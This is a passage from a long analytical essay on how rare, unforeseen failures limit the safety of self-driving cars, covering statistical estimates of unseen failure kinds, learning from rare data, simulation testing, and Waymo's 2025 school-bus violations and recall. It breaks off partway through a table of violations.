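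The estimate is also unreliable when there are few surprises. In the short-list world, there is a one-in-five chance that the estimate is zero because no kind has turned up exactly once. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) calculates that the worst-case mean squared error is about 0.62 divided by the number of observations. For 30 surprises, that is a typical error of about 14 percentage points in the estimated share of future surprises that will be new. Thirty surprises are therefore enough to distinguish a share of 5% from one of 99.7%, but not from one of 15%.

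A harder problem is deciding what counts as one kind. A mattress in the road and a sofa in the road could be two kinds or one. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows how much this choice matters, using data from movement sensors worn on the body. Sorting one set of recordings by activity alone gave 14 kinds. Sorting the same recordings by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement as well gave 78, and the share of the data in poorly covered kinds went up. When the same recordings were divided still more finely, about 95% of the probability lay in kinds with fewer than five examples.

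*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition of a new failure that suits Koopman's argument better. A developer can treat a failure as new if the existing fixes would not have prevented it. The paper also gives an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks it. The usual confidence limits for Good-Turing hold only at a sample size chosen in advance, but a developer wants to keep checking and stop when the result looks good enough.

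They tried the method on records of AI coding assistants, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. The chance that the next session would contain a new kind of failure started at about 15%, and certifying that it had fallen below 10% took about 3,000 sessions on average.

This method would be difficult to apply to cars. Its basic form assumes that every test is an independent sample from the conditions of future use, but a fleet keeps moving into new cities. Li and colleagues can correct for a change in conditions only if they know how the old and new mixtures of tasks differ. They also assume that a failure, once covered, stays covered, which would be false if a regression brought the failure back. They note that no useful limit can be set before testing starts, because a heavy enough tail could break any such limit.

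Good-Turing also doesn't measure severity. In the short-list world, the surprises still undiscovered after 30 million miles occur about five times per 100 million miles. This hardly matters if they only make the car hesitate, but if each one kills somebody, the car's death rate is more than four times the human rate. Pal and colleagues propose weighting each kind of surprise by its consequences, but the weight for a kind nobody has seen would have to be a guess. Li and colleagues accept that sampling cannot put an upper limit on the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage. The problem is less extreme for driving because the damage one car can do is limited, though a fault shared by a whole fleet could do much more.

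### Why rare failures are hard to learn from

The two-world example assumes that engineers can fix a problem perfectly after seeing it once. But cars now learn much of their driving from data, and they may learn very little from a single case.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the essential problem is the rarity of dangerous events combined with the enormous number of variables in a driving scene, rather than the shape of the tail. A neural network learns by estimating, from a batch of examples, which small adjustment to its settings would improve its performance. When only a tiny fraction of the examples involve danger, ordinary driving obscures the useful information.

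Liu and Feng quantify this in a theorem. They assume that ordinary examples contribute nothing on average to the estimated adjustment, and that the squared size of an example's contribution is unrelated to whether the example is dangerous. Under these assumptions, if one example in a million is dangerous, the variance of the estimate is at least a million times what it would be if the network used only dangerous examples. Matching that precision would take at least a million times as many examples. Liu and Feng say that the second assumption is closest to true early in training, and that they make both mainly to simplify the mathematics.

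This problem would remain even if the list of surprises were short, since even ten kinds are hard to learn if each is rare enough. It also gets worse as the car gets safer, because there are fewer failures to learn from. The theorem implies that training on just the dangerous examples would help, but somebody has to identify them first. In an earlier version of the paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng warn that crashes alone may not be enough, because the network also needs examples of near misses in which the car did the right thing.

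In May 2026, Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, published a related analysis, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026). The paper considers a simple network that learns by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts the network slightly after each example or batch. In the paper's model, 90% of the examples belong to one common type of situation with two equally good responses, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. The training data records only one of these responses each time, chosen at random. The other 10% of the examples belong to many rare types, each with a single correct response.

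Every time a rare example appears, it pushes the network in the same useful direction. If its probability is p, the total push after T examples is proportional to pT. The common examples push the network back and forth at random, and in a problem with d dimensions their accumulated effect is about √(T/d). The ratio of signal to noise is therefore:

signal / noise ≈ p√(Td)

The network learns a rare type reliably only when this ratio reaches some fixed level, so the number of examples required grows as 1/(d·p²). A type ten times rarer requires a hundred times as much data. If the rare types follow a Zipf distribution with β = 2, halving the error takes 16 times as much data, and with β = 1.25 it takes about 1,000 times as much. These multiples are the squares of the 4 and 32 that apply when engineers fix each problem perfectly the first time they see it.

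The result depends on several choices. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume the Zipf tail rather than measuring it on roads. Their network has a single hidden layer, and they only conjecture that deeper networks would do worse. They also suggest choosing the correct responses to the rare types independently at random, so that learning one does not help with another. This rules out the kind of generalisation that developers rely on. And the rare examples arrive at their natural frequency, whereas a developer who can find them can show them to the network more often. Mobileye promotes its own tool for getting round the problem, so it has an interest in describing the problem as serious. Even so, it concludes only that simply collecting more data will bring diminishing returns, and that end-to-end learning may still work.

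### Evidence on how heavy the tail is

The most extensive measurements of a heavy tail in driving concern how vehicles move. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, trained a network to predict a vehicle's acceleration a fifth of a second ahead, along with the expected spread of its errors. They then looked at how far the real acceleration departed from the prediction. In nine sets of human driving data and nine of automated driving, a "shifted power law" fitted the departures well. If δ is the probability of a departure larger than σ, measured in units of the expected spread, then:

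δ = (1 + σ/a)^(1/k)

Here a sets the scale, and k is a negative number that makes the tail heavier the further it is from zero. The more common bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, underestimated departures of more than five units by a factor of about 70,000 on average. In simulated traffic based on the bell curve, human drivers had no crashes in 35.3 million miles. With the power law, they had 3.1 crashes per million miles, not far from the real figure of about 2.

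Chen and colleagues assume that the departures follow the same distribution in every traffic situation once the network has accounted for the circumstances, and that positive and negative departures are equally likely. Most of their automated data comes from cars following another vehicle under adaptive cruise control, which is much simpler than driving a taxi through a city. The study gives good reason to expect other vehicles to brake or accelerate sharply more often than a bell curve would predict, but it doesn't show that there are many kinds of surprise. Sudden braking could be a single kind that varies in severity, and a car that kept a safe distance would cope with most of it.

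*The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) bears more directly on the question of kinds. It merged 14 widely used driving data sets and counted the objects in their descriptions of traffic scenes. Some terms, such as "police officer", "ship" and "geese", hardly ever appeared, and even the merged collection had too little data on rare cases for the researchers' purposes. But a rare object isn't necessarily dangerous, because a car doesn't need to identify an object blocking its lane in order to stop for it.

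For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues at Waymo (2025) searched 6.39 million miles of driving logs for unusual situations. An automatic filter picked out 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept roughly 30% of those, which shows how rare such driving is in total. The researchers sorted the scenes into 11 broad categories, including construction, cyclists and a category for everything else. By these categories, Waymo has already seen every kind of unusual situation, but if each scene counts as its own kind, nearly all future surprises will be new.

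So the heavy tail of harmful situations is still an assumption, and Koopman's question mark should stay, though the assumption is plausible given how many odd things happen on roads. Repeated failures, such as Waymo's with stopped school buses, are not evidence for it, because a fix should be able to remove a problem that keeps recurring. An operator could test the assumption by grouping its failures by the fix each one needed and counting how many groups contain only one failure. None of these studies does that for driving.

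Waymo's crash record partly tests this argument. If there is a ceiling, it must be higher than average human performance, at least for injuries, because Waymo's cars have already passed that level on the streets where they operate.

### How many kinds one fix covers

The two-world example also assumes that a fix deals with one kind of surprise and no others. Suppose instead that each fix in the long-list world covers a whole group of kinds. The fleet then has fewer separate things to discover, and each turns up more often:

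| Kinds covered by each fix | Separate fixes needed | Risk remaining after 30 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 99.7% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 100 | 100 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5% |

If each fix covers a thousand kinds of situation, a long list of situations behaves exactly like a short one. Fixes that cover only ten kinds each barely help. So the number of situations on the road matters less than the number of different fixes they require.

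Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. An engineer who noticed only the missed raincoats might add rainy scenes and leave road workers in yellow vests at risk, while one who recognised that the colour was the problem could fix both. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) similarly argue that a system that passes a set of simulation tests after repeated fixes is free only of the bugs those tests can find, and may still fail in situations that differ only slightly.

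Liu and Feng note that people typically learn to drive with less than a hundred hours of training, and suggest that language and vision-language models might eventually help cars do something similar. Such models could make each fix cover far more situations, or make some fixes unnecessary, but only if their driving decisions follow from their reasoning. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* reports that a model can reason about a scene and then choose a path that doesn't match.

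Fixes can also fail or cause new problems. If each attempt in the short-list world works only half the time, and engineers try again whenever the problem returns, 22% of the original risk remains after 30 million miles instead of 5%. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* is mainly about forgetting, in which a driving model loses some of its earlier knowledge when developers train it further on new data. Further training to remove one kind of surprise might therefore create others.

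### Whether caution can replace recognition

A car might not need to recognise a strange situation if it can behave safely anyway. Koopman described a design in which a complex "doer", which may rely on machine learning, drives the car, while a simpler "checker", written as conventional software, monitors whether the car stays within a region that engineers have defined as safe. If the car leaves that region, the checker triggers a safety response such as stopping. Engineers deliberately leave some safe behaviour outside the region to keep the rules simple. A rule against driving too fast to stop for an obstacle would cover sofas, geese and ships without anybody having to list them.

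This is probably the best answer to the heavy-tail argument, because one rule can cover thousands of kinds of rare situations. However, the checker depends on what the car perceives. Koopman suggested established methods for validating most parts of a self-driving car, but he put only question marks for the machine-learning part. His examples included a perception system that missed a person standing next to a light pole. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that hit the back half of an articulated bus it was following, while tracking the front half and ignoring the back. The car had detected the back half, so a rule about keeping its distance would have helped only if the rule had used that detection.

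Such a rule would miss other surprises. Robotaxis have driven into wet concrete in a construction zone and dragged downed power lines and emergency tape along a street. Engineers can write more rules for cases like these, but then they are back to listing situations. Liu and Feng raise a similar difficulty with formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a car will avoid unsafe behaviour. The proofs rest on assumptions about the surroundings that are hard to verify for every rare event.

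Stopping isn't always safe either. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work, often because a car had stopped in a situation it could not handle. Koopman and Widen say that nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents harmed a person, but delaying a fire engine is still a risk, and a crash count would miss it. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian had lost track of the person and was pulling over, which is normally a cautious thing to do.

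Caution also causes problems in ordinary service. If 0.03% of driving is unusual, as Waymo's search suggests, a fleet covering 4 million miles a week will drive about 1,200 of them in unusual situations. Stopping in all of these would block traffic every day, so the car has to judge which ones are dangerous, and it may lack the knowledge to do so. Koopman now thinks that, outside tightly restricted conditions, robotaxis need remote assistants to make some of these judgements. Relying on remote assistants adds another way to fail. In one incident that Koopman and Widen describe, a concert overloaded the mobile phone network and a group of robotaxis stopped on a street unrelated to the event.

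## Covering rare situations in simulation before release

Engineers can create surprises in a simulator, whereas Koopman's argument assumes that a fleet has to wait for them to happen. For example, engineers can have a van run the same red light ten thousand times without hurting anyone, changing the van's speed and the position of a cyclist each time.

Simulation may also be the best answer to the problem that road miles are weaker evidence of a car's safety after each major update. Developers can test every new version of the software against the same simulated dangers before any car installs it. Waymo (2026) says that its software has driven billions of miles in simulation, compared with the nearly 200 million driverless miles it had covered on roads by February. Simulators are also no longer limited to what a fleet has recorded, because generative models, which produce new images and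 video from patterns in their training data, can create scenes that no fleet has encountered. If a simulator could produce everything that happens on the road, in the right proportions, developers could find nearly all the dangerous surprises before release, and monitoring afterwards would mostly confirm that they had.

### Making crashes common without losing count

Suppose one simulated encounter in a million ends in a crash. Estimating that rate with a standard error of 10% requires about 100 crashes, because a count of 100 typically varies by about 10. Producing that many crashes would take about 100 million encounters, and in nearly all of them the car would drive past other cars without incident.

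Importance sampling reduces this number. Engineers make dangerous encounters more common than they really are, then correct for it by giving each encounter a weight:

weight = (true probability of the encounter) / (probability of the encounter in the simulator)

Suppose a simulation makes every kind of crash 10,000 times more likely, raising the rate from one in a million encounters to one in 100. Each simulated crash then counts as a ten-thousandth of a crash. After 10,000 encounters, there are about 100 crashes with a total weight of 0.01, and dividing 0.01 by 10,000 gives the original rate of one in a million. This estimate is as precise as one from 100 million encounters at the original rate, but takes a ten-thousandth of the work.

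The saving depends on the weights being roughly equal. An encounter consists of many small moves by many road users, and its weight is the product of the ratios for those moves. Liu and Feng warn that the variance of such estimates can grow exponentially with the number of variables. For example, if each ratio typically varies by 30% around its average and an encounter includes 100 independent moves, a few encounters with huge weights will dominate the result. About 5,500 simulated encounters then provide only as much information as one ordinary encounter.

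### Training the traffic to be dangerous

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, March 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues kept the weights under control by interfering with the simulated traffic as little as possible. The traffic behaved naturally nearly all the time, and a neural network decided when the most threatening nearby vehicle should do something dangerous, such as cutting in.

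Feng and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself according to a reward. Most moments in traffic hold no danger to learn from, so the training was also subject to the curse of rarity. They therefore deleted the uneventful moments from the training record and joined up the rest, which is why they call the method dense. In one exercise this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The reward penalised crashes with large weights, so the network learned to make the final estimate stable instead of causing as many crashes as it could.

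They then counted how many tests it took to estimate a crash rate to within about 30%:

| Setting | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests in altered traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

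Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove a real Lincoln MKZ among virtual vehicles on the two tracks.

Feng and colleagues checked their estimated crash rate for the simulated highway by also running about 234 million episodes of ordinary traffic. Crashes were 20,000 times as common in the altered traffic, but after weighting, the two crash rates agreed. The check mattered because another way of training the network had produced traffic that caused more and more crashes but led to an underestimate of the crash rate. The check is impractical on a track, where it would take 25 million drives. An estimate from 156 tests might look stable only because a rare crash with a large weight hasn't happened yet.

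### A full examination of one driving system

Members of the same research group published a much broader assessment in October 2026. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a method that outsiders can apply to a self-driving car without knowing how it works inside. In *Part II* (2026), they give the results for a recent version of Autoware.

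The assessment begins with something like a driving test, in which the car faces 14 standard situations, such as a vehicle cutting in or a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, with many variations in distance and speed. To justify testing basic skills, Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of self-driving car crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They grade each variation, typically by how hard the car must brake to avoid a crash, and leave out those in which a crash is unavoidable. The car drives each variation three times and fails the situation if it crashes even once. Autoware passed six of the 14 situations. Its failures included the pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, whom it hit in 79% of runs, and the unprotected left turn, where it crashed in fewer than 3%.

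Liu and colleagues ran Autoware for about 3,500 laps in a simulation of Mcity, a test facility in Michigan, using importance sampling to make dangerous moves by other vehicles more common. They estimated that Autoware would crash about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. This estimate does not show how safe commercial robotaxis are, since researchers use Autoware because they have access to it.

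The laps also exposed three faults that nobody had written into the test. In a small roundabout, when another vehicle edged in at a particular position relative to the car, Autoware tried to change its path and got stuck. Its developers fixed this after Liu and colleagues reported it. The car also failed to yield to aggressive drivers when it had priority, which led to several crashes. And it stopped in the middle of a junction because it predicted that a car facing a red light would keep going, a weakness that Autoware's manual already mentioned.

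The roundabout fault is good evidence for the view that simulation can cover rare situations. It came from an exact arrangement of ordinary things, one of the hardest kinds of rarity to foresee, and the simulator found it without a script. The fault also suggests a weakness in the driving test, which assumes that a car that passes one variation will very probably pass similar ones. Autoware got stuck only at particular positions, so a test at a slightly different position could have missed the fault.

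In all of this, Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the exact position of every road user instead of having it use its sensors. The results therefore cover its decisions but not its perception, which caused many of the failures Koopman describes. Their track tests did include perception. A Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of the Full Self-Driving software faced a dummy vehicle and a dummy child, and it passed all ten tests. But a car that failed a quarter of such tests would still have about a 6% chance of passing ten in a row.

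### Generated worlds and rebuilt roads

These tests involve vehicles and people moving along a fixed set of roads. Developers hope world models will supply much of what the tests lack. A world model is a neural network that predicts, usually as video, how a scene will change when the car acts. For example, NVIDIA's Cosmos-Dreams generates the next camera images in response to what the car has just done, as Pal (2026) explains in *Patronus*.

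Waymo built its world model on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce both camera images and lidar data, the distance measurements that its cars make with lasers. An engineer can describe a scene in words, or change the weather, the road layout or the car's route. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

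So far Waymo has offered demonstrations of the model but no safety results. Its announcement doesn't give the car's failure rate in these scenes or measure how closely the car's behaviour in them matches its behaviour on a real road. A convincing video of a flood is of little use for testing if the water is the wrong depth or reflects the lasers incorrectly.

Dash2Sim, a system built by Ghosh and colleagues, reconstructs work zones from dashcam videos. It works out where the car was by matching the video with street-level photographs that carry GPS positions, then adds depth and tracks the surrounding objects. Ghosh and colleagues rebuilt 4,244 scenes in 17 American cities and tested several planning programs in some of them. The best program, which combined learning with hand-written rules, scored just under 60 out of 100. Programs that relied on learning alone scored between 18 and 40.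 The scenes could be driven through, because the team had kept only those in which a replay of the human driver scored above 90 on a more lenient version of the test.

Further training on the rebuilt scenes reduced another program's sideways error by 65%, so simulation can both expose a weakness and reduce it, at least in other scenes of the same kind. This weakness matters in practice, since Waymo's cars drove into real freeway closures in 2026. However, all the videos came from drivers who got through without incident, so they don't show what happens after a car takes the wrong side of the cones.

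### Cars that reason in words

A car with enough general knowledge might work out what to do in a situation that nobody had simulated. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, which began with *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), are based on this idea. They produce a path for the car and a written explanation of the scene. Alpamayo 1.5 has 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and plans 6.4 seconds ahead. In August, TMTPost (2026) reported that NVIDIA had released a successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, for commercial use.

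The results on rare situations are mixed, and those described here concern the earlier versions. On the nuReasoning benchmark, Huang and colleagues gave Alpamayo 1.5 a score of 50 out of 100, against 73 for the best version of their own model. That comparison favours their model because it had trained on scenes like the benchmark's and Alpamayo had not. A fairer comparison is between versions of their model, where one that learned from both the paths and explanations of the scenes scored 73, against 65 for one that learned from the paths alone.

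Writing out its reasoning while driving did not help the model, though. A version that did so scored 70.2 and took 1.7 seconds to respond, while a similar version without written reasoning scored 70.9 and took 0.2 seconds. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 75 feet in 1.7 seconds and 9 feet in 0.2. The explanations therefore seem more useful for training the model than during driving, which fits the earlier finding that these models don't always follow their own reasoning.

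Larger models can be slower still. Pal ran a compressed Alpamayo 1.5 on a consumer graphics card, where each answer took between 8.4 and 24 seconds, so the 6.4-second plan had expired before it arrived. A robotaxi can carry better hardware, and NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), from November, deals with fitting such models into a car's computer. It is also unclear whether larger models drive better. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reports that a model with 68 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Alpamayo 1.5, did better than both Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in the AlpaSim simulator after training for under a day on a single machine.

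### Replaying a drive and driving it

Huang and colleagues used an open-loop test. The model proposes a path for a recorded scene, and the benchmark scores that path against the recording. The car never drives the proposed path, and the other road users repeat their recorded movements. In a closed-loop test such as AlpaSim, the model controls a simulated car, so its actions affect the situations it faces next.

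The difference matters even for small mistakes. If a model points the car one degree off course, an open-loop test lowers the score slightly and starts the next scene from the recorded position. In a closed-loop test, if the model doesn't correct the error, the car will be about 5 feet to one side after 300 feet. The car may then be in a position that wasn't in the training data, and the model may make a worse mistake.

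*AutoAgent0* (2026) cites results from Fail2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark that pairs familiar routes with altered versions containing rare situations. Seven driving models did 16.3% worse on average on the altered routes. In the paper's own comparison, a model called BevAD succeeded on 83% of the familiar routes and 69% of the altered ones. AutoAgent0 is a safety layer for such models, similar to the checker Koopman proposed. It inspects each path before the car follows it, and if none is acceptable, a vision-language model chooses a recovery manoeuvre. It improved all three driving models the researchers added it to, without retraining. But in some cases the car avoided a crash only to stop, because the safety layer had no suitable manoeuvre to offer.

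Closed-loop tests can also mislead if the simulated traffic yields too readily. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* that some simulators in effect assume other drivers will always yield, so a car that pushes in when it should wait can still score well. They had people compare the paths chosen by leading models with an expert's path in 151 difficult scenes from Waymo's WOD-E2E data set. One model's path introduced a new threat in 65% of the scenes, and another's in 51%.

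Sun and colleagues counted 32 kinds of threat, including merely poor driving, so those figures are less alarming than they sound. Collision threats appeared in 17% of scenes for one model and 9% for the other. More worryingly, 40% of the paths in the top band of the data set's human ratings still introduced some threat. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe in rare situations.

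### What a simulator leaves out

Engineers can use a simulator to find faults without knowing how often a situation occurs. If the software drives into a simulated elephant, they have found a fault whether a real car would meet an elephant once a year or once a century. To estimate a crash rate, however, they must weight each encounter using its true probability. Researchers can measure that probability for common events, and Liu and colleagues based their cut-in tests on 11,701 real examples. Nobody has a comparable record for elephants on the road. If engineers assume that an event happens once in 10 million miles when it really happens once in a million, they will underestimate its contribution to the crash rate tenfold.

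The error is worse when the simulator cannot produce a situation at all. As Feng and colleagues note, importance sampling is sure to be unbiased only if every encounter that could cause a crash has some chance of appearing. Suppose a car really crashes twice in a million encounters, and half of those crashes involve situations the simulator never generates. The simulator will then give a crash rate of one in a million. Running it longer will narrow the margin of error around the wrong number, and no one will be able to tell from the results that half of the crashes are missing.

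Both of the Michigan studies have gaps of this kind. Feng and colleagues list six layers of driving conditions but say they mainly modelled two, moving objects and the shape of the road, and left weather and temporary changes to the road for later. In the 2026 assessment, danger arises when simulated drivers fail to notice a vehicle near them. Liu and colleagues tuned these lapses until the resulting crashes resembled real ones, and the simulated traffic then had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan. This close match mostly shows that the tuning worked. Inattentive drivers can cause many kinds of collision, but tuning their lapses cannot add hazards such as a mattress in the road.

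Developers reply that generative models don't have this limit because they can combine familiar elements into scenes that nobody has recorded. Waymo says that Genie 3 lets it explore situations "never directly observed by our fleet", such as a tropical street with snow on the palm trees. This reply has merit because many surprises on the road are probably new combinations of familiar things, and a generative model could produce in an afternoon situations that a fleet would take decades to encounter.

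The evidence so far is more limited. The roundabout fault shows that a simulator can produce a troublesome arrangement its designers hadn't thought of, but only from elements they had already put into it. Ghosh and colleagues found that planning programs improved with the addition of simulated work zones from more cities, but these were rebuilt from real ones. Waymo has shown that its model can generate invented scenes, but not yet that practising in them leads to fewer mistakes on the road.

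A generated scene also has to contain whatever makes the real one dangerous. A model could easily draw Koopman's person and dog with what looks like a clear gap between them, but if it has learned from how things look, it may well leave out the nearly invisible leash. A person or a search program also has to choose which of the millions of possible combinations to generate.

Operators already search their driving logs for unusual events, so they could test the developers' reply by checking how often the simulator had produced something similar beforehand. If it usually had, that would be strong evidence that simulation covers most rare situations. Waymo's announcement of its world model doesn't include this figure.

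## Waymo and stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

Developers can anticipate stopped school buses without a world model. When an American school bus picks up or drops off pupils, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, and other drivers must generally stop and wait until it has finished. Passing it is illegal in all fifty states. Other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses between 2014 and 2023, according to NHTSA figures in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

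Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses dozens of times from 2025 onwards, partly because of a software update, and kept doing so after the company sent out a fix. Koopman's drive/fail/fix cycle should work well on a failure that recurs this often, so the case is a good test of whether a company notices a repeated failure quickly and whether its fix works.

### How an update made the cars drive on

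Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which it filed with NHTSA in December 2025. Its cars have features that keep them from obstructing what Waymo calls priority vehicles, including city buses and school buses. These features are usually sensible, since a car that has stopped where a bus needs to pull out should move. They had been in the software for some time without causing this problem.

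A driverless release dated 20 August 2025 changed a different part of the software, the method for predicting other road users' intentions. After that, a car could correctly slow down or stop for a school bus with flashing lights, but while it waited, the system would sometimes calculate from the new predictions that the car was holding up the bus or another priority vehicle. The software then prioritized moving out of the way over waiting, and the car drove on with the stop arm still out.

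So a car could recognise a school bus, respond to its signals and pass it anyway. The failure came from the interaction between the new prediction method, which may well have been better on average, and the rule about keeping out of the way, which was reasonable on its own. It was rare in that it needed a particular misjudgement at a particular moment, and most encounters with school buses presumably ended properly. But it was a regression in a situation that occurs in every American city each school day. Waymo did not explain in the recall report why its tests before release had missed the failure. The gradual rollout didn't catch it either. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the earliest event that Waymo traces to the release happened on 22 September.

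The August release doesn't explain every violation. Waymo's engineers found the fault while investigating why the cars were passing stopped school buses more often, which implies that the cars had sometimes done so before. In Austin, Texas, cameras recorded violations from the first week of school in August, about a month before Waymo's earliest known case.

The videos also suggest that the violations had more than one cause. Reporters from the Austin television station KXAN watched the district's footage for NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Some of the cars stopped briefly and then drove round the bus, which fits Waymo's explanation. Others didn't stop at all, or passed the first of the bus's two stop arms and braked abruptly beside the bus. Those cars seem more likely to have failed to recognise the signals in time. If there were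 several causes, removing the regression would have reduced violations to an earlier rate, but not eliminated them.

### How the problem came to light

On 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. Police issued no citation. Waymo found the event through field monitoring, its own review of how its cars behave on the road, and only later identified it as the first known result of the August release. In October, its engineers saw that such events had become more frequent and traced the cause.

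On the same date, somebody in Atlanta filmed a Waymo car going round a school bus while children were getting off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped at first. It then steered round the front of the bus, near the children, and drove along the full length of its left side, past the stop arm. It is unclear whether this is the event that Waymo's monitoring found, because the car in that event only slowed, while the car in NHTSA's account stopped.

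NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to the video, which existed only because a bystander had a phone out. Its file then contained one incident, from the media, and none from the manufacturer. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the investigators concluded that similar earlier incidents were very likely. They were right, but the video could not show how many there had been or why they had happened.

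Austin's school district had much better evidence, although it took some time to notice the pattern. In 2024 it installed BusPatrol cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. BusPatrol's staff check the possible violations and discard the doubtful ones. The district's police then review the rest and mail a citation to the car's registered owner, which for a driverless taxi is Waymo. Bus drivers had not told the police about Waymo. The police discovered the pattern when they reviewed the footage, their assistant chief, Travis Pickford, said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By the time the district wrote to Waymo on 29 October, the cameras had recorded 12 violations over about ten weeks.

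Each of these methods had a different blind spot:

| How people learned of it | What it supplied | What it would have missed alone |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's field monitoring | Uncited events, a rising rate and the cause | Probably cases in which the car did not register the bus's signals |
| Bystander's video | One well-documented event, which led to a federal investigation | The number of events and the cause |
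| Police citations | Formal notice to Waymo of individual violations | The 22 September event and anything no officer or camera saw |
| Austin's stop-arm cameras | A continuing count that did not depend on Waymo | The cause, and events in places without such cameras |

The entry for field monitoring is partly an inference. Waymo told KXAN that the flashing lights and stop sign on the Atlanta bus were not visible to its car. If so, a search of the car's logs for extended stop arms might well have found nothing. The citations in Austin were based on the camera footage, so they were not an independent source. In a city without cameras, a citation would have required a police officer at the scene. A system based only on crash reports would have missed the problem, because Waymo reported no collisions.

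Waymo's monitoring was the only source that could explain the failure, and it appears to have worked reasonably well. But outsiders can't easily tell how much the company's response depended on it. Waymo decided to send out a fix on 30 October, the day after Austin's letter and 13 days after NHTSA opened its investigation. The company's chronology in the recall report mentions neither the letter nor the investigation. In December, NHTSA asked Waymo how it had first learned of each incident (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

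### The November fix

Waymo sent out the change as a hotfix, an update outside its normal release schedule. The update stopped the software from prioritising getting out of a vehicle's way over waiting for a school bus, and included other improvements to the cars' behaviour around buses. It reached the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November, so the last cars received it eight weeks after the first known event.

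On 5 November, Waymo also wrote to the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) about the update. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November with Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). By then they had counted 19 violations, five of them since Waymo's letter. In the most alarming, on 14 November, a car stopped while a student crossed in front of it, then drove on while the student was still in the road. The lawyers concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required".

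The complaint about speed was fair, but those five violations don't show that the hotfix failed. They had all happened by 14 November, three days before the rollout finished, so the cars involved may still have been running the old software. Austin ISD couldn't check this, and Waymo's letter had led it to believe the update was already in place.

The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo declined and said the update had meaningfully improved the cars' performance. The pause would have suspended service for about eight hours a day, including both rush hours. It was also the only measure certain to stop the violations while engineers worked out whether the update was enough.

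In an email of 24 November, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked whether Waymo had stopped operating at those hours, whether it had a suitable fix, and whether it planned to file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board looked at evidence that included how often human drivers improperly pass school buses, and decided on a recall on 2 December. The company filed it on 10 December.

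Recall 25E084 covered 3,067 vehicles. It was a formal notice of a safety defect and changed nothing on the cars, because they all already had the new software. Waymo listed 12 citations linked to the defect, all for events between 25 September and 14 November. Austin's cameras alone had recorded 19 violations by then, so the recall notice did not account for at least seven of them.

### Violations after the fix

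One of Waymo's cars passed another bus in Austin on 1 December, two weeks after the rollout finished and before Waymo filed the recall. Students were boarding at the time, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving*. The district showed Waymo a video of the incident. It reported further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 and 14 January.

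Putting the district's counts beside the dates of the rollout gives a rough measure of how much the hotfix helped:

| Period | Software on Waymo's cars | Violations in Austin | Average per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 5 November 2025 | Before the hotfix | 14 | 1.3 |
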